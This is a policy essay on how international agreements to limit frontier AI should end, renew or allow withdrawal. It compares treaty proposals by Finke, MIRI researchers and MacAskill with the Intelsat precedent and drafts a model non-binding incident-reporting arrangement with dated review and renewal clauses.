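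| The old text is the starting point for negotiation | Forces a fresh decision | A different draft on the table six months before expiry; renewal only for fixed terms | Negotiators still know the old numbers best |
| Nobody pays attention any more | Removes the cause for a while | Default outcome of lapse, with a named official who must call the meeting | Renewals can become routine |

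## End dates and exits in proposed frontier AI agreements

The most detailed proposals for limiting frontier AI are draft treaties or assume a treaty. Their withdrawal clauses give states legal permission to leave, which no state needs under a non-binding agreement. The proposals are still useful to someone drafting a declaration because they address how a limit on AI should end, which the declarations governments have adopted do not.

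### Finke's criteria for relaxing a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states that have limited the computing power used to train AI should raise the limit. Finke assumes that the agreement is among the NATO countries and China, and that some states outside it have some ability to build frontier AI, but less than the members. Finke calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition.

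The analysis draws on treaty law but assumes that enforcement is weak, that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and that the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. Most of its reasoning also applies to non-binding agreements, which would work under much the same conditions.

Finke looked for a model in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified a condition under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly set out how a state could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

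The paper therefore proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition. Accuracy means the condition reflects whether the risks are under control, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Verifiability means all parties can tell, from evidence they trust, whether the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty means a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Precedent means states have used a similar condition successfully before.

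| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to build AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
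| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Left for the parties to decide later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are Finke's ratings, although the paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify because it depends only on the date, but it is inaccurate because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Finke adds that the date can itself increase the danger. Developers confident that the agreement will lapse can use the months before expiry to prepare for rapid expansion. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The deadline also gives interested companies an obvious moment to lobby. Finke still considers a fixed limit useful as a stopgap while the parties work out something better.

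Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care less about accuracy.

Finke does not convert the ratings to numbers, but doing so shows how much depends on this ranking. If low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3, and all four criteria have equal weight, the fixed time limit scores 9, the most of any fully rated condition. If accuracy has a weight of 4, sovereignty 3, verifiability 2 and precedent 1, progress in preparedness leads with 23, and the fixed time limit scores 19, the same as having no condition.

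Governments can leave a non-binding agreement whatever its condition for ending, so the sovereignty ratings matter much less. If we drop those ratings and weight the other criteria 3, 2 and 1, having no condition and progress in preparedness both score 14, and the fixed limit scores 12. The ratings are too coarse to settle the choice, but they support the view that an end date adds less to a non-binding agreement than to a treaty.

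### Five years to decide what counts as safe

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with effects of AI such as cyberattacks and job losses. Preparedness is the most accurate condition in the table, but nobody has worked out how to tell when there is enough of it.

The parties could leave the judgement to a council of experts. But a government might worry more about unemployment than the council did, or be more cautious about every kind of risk, and would then see the council's decision as a loss of control.

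A technical test would leave less room for such disagreements, but it could produce the wrong result. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A relaxation condition based on the closed trial alone could have raised the limit too early.

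Counting incidents has a similar weakness, because a quiet year under a limit would not show that development without the limit was safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If the limit ends only once a global AI project includes a particular state, that state can keep the limit in force by staying out.

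Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply from the start, for an initial term of five years. During that time the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

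Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research. Governments added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order for AI, with restrictions first and the conditions for lifting them afterward, because the technology moves so much faster.

The renewal rule is the weakest part of this design. Finke wants the parties themselves to approve the relaxation conditions, so that the new organization cannot impose terms that are too lax or too strict. That would involve 33 governments, NATO's 32 members and China. If each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, as the section on renewal rules assumes in its model, all 33 would agree only about 18% of the time. A government that wanted the limit to lapse could also refuse the two-year extension.

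Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide on renewal if unanimity looks too unlikely. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance of renewal would rise to about 90%, but the other 31 governments might then see little reason to sign.

The recommendation also leaves unclear what happens if the parties cannot agree. An agreement that "should end after 5 years" would presumably lapse, but Finke lists termination as something the parties would choose. The paper also does not specify whether they could extend the agreement a second time. A drafter who borrows the design should settle both points in the text.

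### Where the four months' notice comes from

Finke's proposal would also let a signatory withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The length of the notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins building a data centre to house them. The signatories would need to be free to respond before that country catches up.

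The time available depends on how quickly the country can build. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. According to data from Epoch AI, a research group, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months. Finke uses the shorter figure, so a signatory that gives notice the day construction begins would be free of the limit at about the time the new data centre could open.

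If the notice period were twelve months, the signatory might have to wait eight months while the other country trained its model. Four months is also too long if the signatory discovers the building site late. With a two-month delay, the new data centre could be running for two months before the signatory was free to respond. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would call for a shorter period. Reliable monitoring of chips would allow a longer one, because the signatories would detect the threat earlier. Four months is fairly short by the standards of existing treaties, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied.

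This calculation covers only the government that wants to leave. The governments that stay also need time, because a leading AI power already has large data centres and could start a prohibited training run as soon as its notice period ended. Four months may be enough for a rival with idle chips, but not for one that has to build data centres first. The same problem arose during the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium, because the Soviet Union could prepare its tests before announcing them.

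Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, partly because states have disputed withdrawals under similar clauses. Many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, do not accept that North Korea validly left it.

### A halt with no end date

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, reject a fixed term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains their draft of a binding agreement for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. States would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a level several existing models exceed, and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move large groups of AI chips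 into monitored facilities and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

The agreement would have no end date. A state could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. This condition for withdrawal comes from Cold War arms control. During the notice period, the state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even after it left, the other parties could use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A related draft treaty has almost the same withdrawal article, but notice goes to a different international body.

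The notice period is three times as long as Finke's because Scher and colleagues want time to make sure that a departing government no longer has the means to race, whereas Finke wants to free a government before an outsider catches up with it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

They also describe what might justify lifting the halt:

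- Researchers have built up a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

Governments could add other requirements, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment. The conditions appear only in the explanation of the proposal, not in its articles, so meeting them would not end anything automatically. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would still have to amend the agreement by consensus. All parties would attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could change the articles.

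The agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* includes one short expiry date. The head of its technical body could change important thresholds in an emergency, but the change would last at most thirty days without the Council's approval. Participants in a non-binding agreement could use the same arrangement so that officials can respond quickly but can't permanently change the text on their own.

### When the danger has no expiry date

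Scher and colleagues oppose a short halt because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Leaders who agreed to a long halt could still end it early if they became convinced a shorter one was acceptable.

Other researchers hope to shorten the wait by using AI systems to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments can count on this, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and systems capable enough to solve it may be dangerous.

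Suppose governments reach the deadline without deciding anything, and the probability that the danger remains is *p*. This argument favours continuing the halt by default if *p* times the harm from ending too early is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm from continuing too long. If ending too early would do fifty times as much harm, continuation is the better default whenever *p* is above about 2%. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful should prefer continuation only if *p* is above 50%. Much of the disagreement about an end date is therefore about how bad an early lapse would be.

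The calculation assumes that the halt would hold. Scher and colleagues concede that it might not, because a country outside the agreement or a secret project in a member country could continue the halted work. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A halt with no end date could also outlast its purpose. Since any amendment needs the consent of both the United States and China, either could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, perhaps to keep inspectors in its rival's data centres. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider an unrestricted race more dangerous, because whoever controlled superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence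 is close, because if it is decades away, governments would bear the burden of monitoring for a long time before it prevented anything.

Restricting research addresses the improvement of algorithms under a fixed limit on computing power, which an end date does not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at an unchanged limit would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start (3⁵). Finke would limit only computing power, and accepts that AI would continue to improve under the limit. The limit could therefore become much looser in practice before the parties agreed to relax it.

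The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. A drafter who does not want to restrict research could instead reduce the limit every year. At the estimated rate, the limit would have to fall to a third of its previous value each year to hold capability steady.

The MIRI researchers do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement immediately, and they describe a hypothetical path that begins with non-binding steps. The United States and China first issue a joint declaration that rules out some uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. Negotiations on limits come later.

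These early steps have no end dates, and the path has no rule for what happens if the talks stall. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 have the same gap. Scher and colleagues' argument for unlimited duration is also weaker for these steps than for the halt itself, because a declaration that expired during the early stages would not free anyone to build superintelligence.

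### Interim terms at Intelsat

Governments can also agree from the start that their first terms are temporary. Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, began on temporary terms in 1964.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explain why Intelsat's founders chose interim terms. The United States wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union, so it offered to renegotiate later in return for control at the start. It began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, giving the Europeans a stronger position in the later negotiations. American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

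The interim Intelsat agreement, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), had no expiry date. Under article XV, it remained in effect until permanent terms ("definitive arrangements") entered into force. Article IX required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented all shades of opinion. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to seek to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970.

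A government could leave in the meantime on three months' notice, but its satellite operator still had to pay what it owed, including an agreed sum for future costs under existing contracts.

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. Governments then agreed on a text only after more than two years, three conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. The permanent agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, more than three years after the target date. It capped the American share of the vote at 40%. Intelsat also took over management of the network from Comsat, an American company, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

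Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, and the delay in replacing them let the United States keep its majority for longer. But they did not become permanent, even though they continued by default. This counts against the claim that a temporary arrangement needs an expiry date to stop it from becoming permanent. Intelsat relied instead on deadlines for a committee to report and for a government to call a conference.

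With a real expiry date in January 1970, the members might have reached an agreement sooner, because without an agreement they would have had satellites in orbit and no agreed rules for running them. They might equally have rushed to extend the old terms.

Intelsat is an imperfect precedent for a non-binding limit on AI. It was a binding agreement about a shared business with an estimated initial cost of $200 million, and its members wanted the service to continue. Governments restricting their own AI developers might be less willing to spend two years negotiating permanent terms.

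### MacAskill's interim project and one-month pause

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) contains a draft treaty that adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Under the treaty, nine founding countries would develop AGI together and would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 operations. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority.

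MacAskill's proposed treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due no more than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever came sooner. One of his aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He says the specific terms are almost certainly wrong and that he wrote them out to make the idea easier to test.

Combining an event with a fixed date makes the deadline harder to evade. If AGI arrived in 2030, the permanent terms would be due by 2035. If it arrived after 2040 or never, they would be due in 2045. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when developers had reached AGI. A government that benefited from the interim terms could press the committee to delay that decision, but the permanent terms would still be due in 2045.

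However, the draft does not specify what happens if governments miss the deadline. Amending the treaty is a major decision, and the other members could not reach the required two-thirds of votes without the United States. The American government could therefore prolong the interim terms by withholding its votes, unless the text made those terms lapse.

The timing may also favour the leading country. The Intelsat bargain worked partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its lead in AI grows. Five years after AGI, the other founders might have very little leverage. The draft offers them some protection before then, since leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Those powers would probably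 do more than the deadline to get the American government to negotiate.

A second MacAskill proposal, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would begin negotiations earlier. An international convention would start when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and a panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to help decide when that had happened. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems that very rapid AI progress would cause. Those countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify the pause.

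A month is a short time to conclude even one treaty. Intelsat's interim agreement took two years from the American law that began the process. MacAskill chose a month because a government might accept it. If the United States were well over a month ahead of its rivals, it could pause without losing its lead. Much of the drafting could also happen before the pause.

The convention could continue if governments needed more time, but the plan has no renewal rule. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If China did not pause, a one-month pause and six one-month extensions would use up that lead. An American president would therefore find each extension harder to approve than the one before, unless China had joined the pause and both sides could check it.

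The American promise to pause could be non-binding, although the treaties from the convention would be binding. A president could make the promise as a statement of national policy, and a later president could withdraw it before AI reached the threshold.

### What would work in a non-binding agreement

Several of these terms do not need legal force. Participants in a non-binding agreement can set an end date, hold a review conference or require someone to present new terms by a deadline. They can also adopt a limit first and agree later on the conditions for relaxing it, as Finke proposes.

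In a non-binding declaration, a notice period would become a political promise, and a government that left without notice would damage its reputation. The "extraordinary events" test would achieve less, because it could only encourage a government to explain its withdrawal, whereas in a treaty it restricts the lawful grounds for withdrawing. A drafter could drop the test and ask for written reasons instead.

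The duty to surrender chips on leaving would not work in a voluntary agreement, because a government that leaves in order to build more powerful AI is very unlikely to give up its hardware first. Scher and colleagues mention some methods that rely less on goodwill, such as kill switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but do not include them in their own draft. Governments that trusted an agreement enough to install such switches would have little reason to avoid a treaty. Detailed duties and penalties of this kind could also cast doubt on a statement that the text is non-binding.

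Some calls for restraint propose a duration but no agreement text that could include an end date. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development by a year or two. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally.

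Delaying AI development by a year or two is different from making an agreement that lasts a year or two. Developers could reach a certain capability in 2030 instead of 2028, for example, without the slowdown ending on a particular day. To turn the delay into an agreement with a sunset clause, governments would have to specify what developers must not do and until when.

| Proposal | Legal form | Duration | Renewal or replacement | Leaving early | Usable in a non-binding text |
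|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke, 2026 | Assumes a treaty | Five years | Parties agree on relaxation conditions, extend by two years or terminate | Four months' notice after extraordinary events | Nearly all of it, with notice as a political promise |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Binding | Unlimited | Review every three years; the United States and China must agree to any amendment | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | Reviews, notice and thirty-day emergency changes |
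| First steps on the MIRI path | Non-binding | None stated | Governments move on to stronger commitments | No rule | All of it, though it needs a rule for stalled talks |
| MacAskill's AGI project, 2026 | Binding | Interim | Permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | No rule | The deadline for new terms, with a default outcome added |
| MacAskill's convention, 2026 | National promise, followed by treaties | One month | Extension possible, with no renewal rule | No rule | The pause, if others can verify it |
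| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Public appeal, non-binding | A delay of a year or two | None | None | Only after governments define the limit and its end date |
| For comparison: Intelsat, 1964 | Binding | Until permanent terms took effect | Report due by 1969, then a conference | Three months' notice and payment of debts | The dated duties to report and call a conference |

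## Drafting the clause: a worked example

A drafter who borrows a dated review or a deadline from a proposed treaty has to remove the treaty language. The clause also has to work when a participant refuses to renew, during a crisis, and when nobody is paying attention.

### Words that suggest a treaty

Foreign ministries reserve certain words for treaties. Britain's official guide is the FCDO's *Treaties and MOUs* (2022). An earlier edition, quoted in a Council of Europe paper, describes a memorandum of understanding (MOU) as a record of commitments whose form and wording show that it is not meant to be legally binding. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, lists the substitutes for treaty terms one by one in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology or blocks*.

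The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* dates from 2008 or earlier, but the United States repeated the guidance's main points in a recent submission to the International Law Commission. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, publishes a similar list with a model text in *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*.

| Treaty wording | British practice | US guidance | Australian guidance |
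|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Arrangement, understanding, MOU | Avoid; the title "MOU" does not settle the matter | Arrangement, MOU, joint statement |
| Party | Participant | Participant | Participant, partner, government |
| Article | Paragraph | No advice | Paragraph |
| Shall | Will | Should, intend to, expect to; avoid "will" | Will |
| Agree | Accept, approve, decide | Avoid | Accept, approve, jointly decide |
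| Enter into force | Come into operation, come into effect | "Is to come into operation", "activities are to commence" | Come into effect, commence |
| Continue in force | Continue in operation | No advice | Remain in effect |
| Terminate | No substitute; samples use "terminated" | No advice | No substitute; model text uses "terminated" |
| Done at | Signed at | Avoid | Signed at |
| Equally authentic (of translations) | Equally valid | Do not mention | Equally valid |

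The main conflict is over "will", which Hill recommends in place of "shall" and the State Department advises against because, in American practice, a promise with "will" may still be binding. A text for both governments can avoid the word by using "intend to" for what governments are supposed to do. Forteau describes a case about guidelines that American and European regulators had said they "intend to apply on a voluntary basis". The European Court of Justice held that this phrase was enough to show the guidelines were not binding, and it did not examine the other verbs.

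The present tense is enough for dates, as in "This Arrangement comes into operation on 1 March 2027". "Enter into force" is riskier because, as Forteau notes, the International Court of Justice in *Somalia v. Kenya* treated a provision on entry into force as a sign that the text was binding.

"Ceases to operate" is better than "terminates" for describing the agreement's end. Colombia told the UN that it keeps rules on termination out of its non-binding texts, though British and Australian lawyers evidently tolerate "terminated". "Terminated" also suggests that somebody has to act, whereas an expiry clause must take effect without any action.

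A drafter should also avoid the word "agreement" in a document meant for signature, including in its title. The United Kingdom and the United States both asked the Commission to stop using the word for non-binding texts, though the Commission kept it for its own project, as Fife explains.

Governments also differ on whether a disclaimer is necessary. According to Forteau, Britain considers clear terminology sufficient, France routinely asks for a disclaimer, and Russia requires one. In a group of ten governments, at least one will probably want a disclaimer, and including it adds only one sentence.

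Some promises are unsuitable for a non-binding text, however carefully they are worded. The American submission lists three that need a binding agreement: obligations to share costs, the allocation of intellectual property, and legal immunities for staff working abroad. Cost-sharing and immunities affect how participants can set up a secretariat.

### The American duty to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US Secretary of State to send Congress international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. Congress extended the act to some non-binding texts in 2022, and the State Department issued a rule to carry out the change in October 2023 (State Department, 2023).

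The duty covers "qualifying non-binding instruments", which are texts that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or that the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) lists factors that count towards significance, including effects on the budget or on Americans' rights, and interest from Congress or the public. A short term does not by itself exempt a text from the duty.

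Suppose the United States signs the ten-state text on 15 February 2027 and it takes effect on 1 March. The responsible officials have fifteen days, until 2 March, to send it to the State Department's treaty lawyers. Congress receives it by the end of March, with an explanation of the president's legal authority and of any new law needed to carry it out. The department must publish the text by 29 June, 120 days after it takes effect.

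The duty has two large exceptions. Texts concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies do not qualify, so the choice of lead agency can determine whether Congress sees an AI arrangement. The State Department also will not usually submit texts from the regular work of bodies such as the UN and the G20 if they become public within 30 days. A summit declaration might therefore be exempt even if a separate arrangement among ten states would have to be submitted.

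It is unclear whether renewals of non-binding texts must be reported to Congress. Under the rule, an extension of a binding agreement counts as a new agreement, but the criteria for non-binding texts include no similar provision. They also give more weight to a new policy than to continuing cooperation. Congress could therefore receive the original text and never learn that the participants had renewed it. A promise to publish each renewal would make that information available.

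Compliance has been uneven. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that government auditors made seven recommendations in June 2026, including more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, a legal website, has sued over late and missing publications, and on 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Failure to report a text does not affect its status. British ministers have no comparable duty, since the government need not notify Parliament of non-binding texts, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure.

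### The dates

In the invented example, ten governments want to tell one another about serious AI incidents. Two of them host leading AI developers. A small coordination unit ("the Unit") keeps a shared register inside one government's AI institute.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Arrangement starts | Nobody |
| 1 December 2027 | Reviewers chosen | The Unit |
| 1 June 2028 | Independent review published | Three reviewers |
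| 1 October 2028 | Renewal meeting held by this date | All participants |
| 31 December 2028 | Last day to confirm renewal | Each participant |
| 28 February 2029 | Arrangement expires unless renewed | Nobody |
| 31 May 2029 | Unit closes | The Unit and its host |

The reviewers have a year of evidence to draw on and three months to write the review. Ministries then have four months to read it before the meeting, and three more to decide. The last two months before expiry are for planning for either a lapse or the next term.

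The calendar has a weakness if the United States takes part. The presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the new term begins on 20 January 2029. The outgoing administration would confirm renewal, and its successor would inherit the decision five weeks before expiry (see the first test below).

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

> **1. Term.** This Arrangement comes into operation on 1 March 2027. It ceases to operate at 24:00 UTC on 28 February 2029 unless the Participants renew it under paragraph 3.

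A fixed hour in a fixed time zone prevents disagreements like the one Washington and Beijing could have had over "by November" and "in November". Counting 24 months from signature would be worse, because ten governments may sign on different days.

> **2. Review.** By 1 December 2027 the Unit is to draw three reviewers by lot from the Participants' nominees. Nobody who works for a Participant or an AI developer is eligible. By 1 June 2028 the reviewers are to publish a report on the first twelve months. It is to cover the incidents reported, known incidents that went unreported, the results of two unannounced test alerts, and the national laws and contracts that rely on this Arrangement.

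Drawing lots stops one government from blocking the choice of reviewers, though it may produce a weak panel. The test alerts give the reviewers something to judge if no serious incident occurs in the first twelve months. Each alert takes officials' time and may embarrass a government that fails to answer.

> **3. Renewal.** The Participants intend to meet by 1 October 2028 to consider the report. This Arrangement continues for 24 months if at least six Participants confirm in writing, by 31 December 2028, that they wish to continue. It continues only among those that confirm. Silence does not count as confirmation, and neither does a confirmation sent before the report is public. The Participants intend to publish each renewal within 30 days.

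Under this rule, renewal takes a majority, so no single government can end the arrangement for the rest, but each government stays in only if it consents. The review affects whether the arrangement continues because the governments cannot renew it without the report. The drawback is that a late report could end a useful arrangement, and a government that wanted the arrangement to lapse would have a reason to obstruct the reviewers.

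> **4. Limit on renewals.** The Participants can renew this Arrangement twice. Each renewal postpones the dates in paragraphs 2, 3, 5 and 6 by 24 months. This Arrangement ceases to operate on 28 February 2033 at the latest. Governments that wish to cooperate after that date intend to adopt a new text.

Without a limit, renewal can become a habit, as it did for the American republics' bureau. A six-year limit allows three reviews before someone has to justify the arrangement from the beginning. The participants could still readopt the same text in 2033, but they would have to do so openly. The drawback is that even a register that works well will need a new negotiation, perhaps at a bad time. The limit suits reporting better than it would suit a cap on AI training, because knowing when a cap will end gives developers a reason to prepare for a race afterward.

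> **5. The Unit.** The Unit has no more than eight staff, whom the host government employs under its own law. Their contracts and any funding that the Participants offer end by 31 May 2029. After this Arrangement ceases to operate, the Unit's only tasks are to carry out paragraph 6 and publish its accounts.

National employment avoids the need for immunities, and voluntary funding avoids an obligation to share costs. The final three months give the staff time to close the files, but not to find the Unit a new purpose. But good specialists may refuse a two-year job, and those who accept will start looking for another in the autumn of 2028. The host also gains influence over the Unit. Other governments resented this kind of influence when the US Secretary of State alone supervised the bureau.

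> **6. Shared data.** By 31 May 2029 the Unit is to return or delete each confidential report, whichever the Participant that sent it prefers, and to publish a list of incidents without the developers' names. If a Participant leaves earlier, the Unit is to treat its reports in the same way within three months. The Participants intend to keep confidential information from these reports secret until 28 February 2034.

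The last sentence of the draft is a survival clause, which sets out what happens to developers' information after the end date. Developers will report more candidly if they know this. However, nobody can check that ten governments have deleted every copy from their own computers. Deletion also destroys evidence that later investigators might want, so the Unit publishes an anonymous list first.

> **7. Status.** This Arrangement records political commitments. It does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and it is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter. The Participants do not regard its terms, renewal or expiry as evidence of what the law requires, or as a precedent for any later text.

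The UN registers treaties under Article 102 of its Charter, and the clause, like the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, rules out this registration. Forteau notes that readers generally consider the Act non-binding for this reason, although it contains words such as "agree". The clause mentions renewal to address the fear that repeating a promise will make it legally binding. A tribunal rejected that idea in the South China Sea case, where China argued that a series of political statements had together become binding.

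The final words protect governments that accept a 24-month term or a six-vote rule here but would refuse either in a treaty. Governments that hope the arrangement will grow into a treaty lose an argument they could have used later. Even so, the next negotiators can still use the old text as their starting point.

### Test one: a major power refuses

Suppose nine governments confirm by 31 December, and the tenth, which hosts one of the two groups of leading developers, refuses. The arrangement continues among the nine. The Unit returns or deletes the tenth government's reports, and the register loses perhaps half of the incidents that matter most.

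The nine committed themselves before they knew who would leave, and some may no longer think the register is worth the trouble. The new American administration has no chance to give its own answer either. An addition to paragraph 3 solves both problems:

> The Unit is to publish the list of confirmations on 2 January 2029. Until the end of 15 February 2029, any Participant can confirm late or withdraw its confirmation. This Arrangement continues only if at least six confirmations stand at the end of that day.

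If each of the nine then has an 80% chance of staying, independently of the others, the arrangement has about a 91% chance of surviving. At 60%, its chance falls to about 48%. Survival now depends on whether the smaller group still finds the register useful. But the government that refused has six weeks to persuade others to follow it, and the Unit's staff don't find out what will happen to them until less than two weeks before expiry.

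The text also does not cover a refusal by the host government, which would leave the other nine without the Unit. The drafter should name a reserve host at the start, preferably a country without a leading developer.

### Test two: a serious incident a month before expiry

On 28 January 2029 an AI system disrupts hospitals in three participating countries. If six governments have already confirmed, the arrangement continues and nothing needs to change. If only five have, the original text would have ended the exchange of information on 28 February, before the investigation was finished. The addition from the first test gives a sixth government 18 days to change its mind.

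It may still decline, so the investigation needs a separate rule in paragraph 6:

> If a Participant reports an incident before this Arrangement ceases to operate, the Participants intend to keep exchanging information about it directly between their contact points until 31 August 2029. Before the Unit closes, it is to pass them the file. The Participants are to return or delete the reports by 30 September 2029. This does not extend this Arrangement for any other purpose.

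Extending the whole arrangement after any serious incident would be simpler, but governments would then argue over what counted as serious, and a government that wanted more time could exaggerate a minor failure. Under this rule, exaggerating a failure would keep only one file open for six months. The drawback is that a second incident on 1 March would have no channel, even if the same system caused it.

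Public alarm could also lead all ten governments to renew a text that the reviewers had found useless. The clause can't prevent this, and probably shouldn't, but it limits the mistake to 24 months and puts the reviewers' findings on record.

### Test three: everybody forgets

If ministers change and nobody calls the meeting or sends a confirmation, the arrangement ends on 28 February 2029 under paragraph 1, which is the intended default. In practice, junior officials might go on sending reports out of habit to a register that no longer has a mandate, and developers would not know whether the promise of secrecy still covered them.

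Forgetting earlier does more damage. If the participants put forward no reviewers in 2027, there is no report, and under paragraph 3 no confirmation can count. Governments that remembered the date in January 2029 would find that they couldn't renew. Three additions deal with these failures:

> The head of the Unit is to write to each Participant's foreign minister on 1 September 2028, 1 December 2028 and 1 February 2029, stating the expiry date and the confirmations received, and is to publish each letter. If the reviewers have not published a report by 1 June 2028, the Unit is to publish its own figures in place of the report by 1 July 2028. When this Arrangement ceases to operate, the register is to stop accepting reports and display a notice that the Arrangement has ended.

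The letters matter because renewal depends heavily on how many parties respond. In the earlier ten-party model, at 95% support, raising the response rate from 60% to 90% increases the chance of collecting six approvals from about 56% to over 99%. Staff whose contracts are about to end are unlikely to forget the date, but they also want renewal, so the letter is limited to facts that others can check. The Unit's own figures are a poor substitute for an independent review because its staff want renewal, but they remove the incentive to obstruct the reviewers that the original paragraph 3 created.

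If six governments still don't reply after three published letters, the arrangement should lapse.

### A checklist for someone else's clause

Most faults are visible in the text, the budget or the calendar. A reader with little time should first look for the default outcome, because the other provisions depend on it.

| Fault | Visible sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No default outcome | An end date and a renewal procedure, but no rule for when nobody acts | A sentence that begins "If the Participants take no decision" |
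| Uncertain date | "After two years", "by the next summit", or no time zone | A calendar date and an hour |
| Review with no consequence | The renewal paragraph does not mention the review | Renewal only after the report is public |
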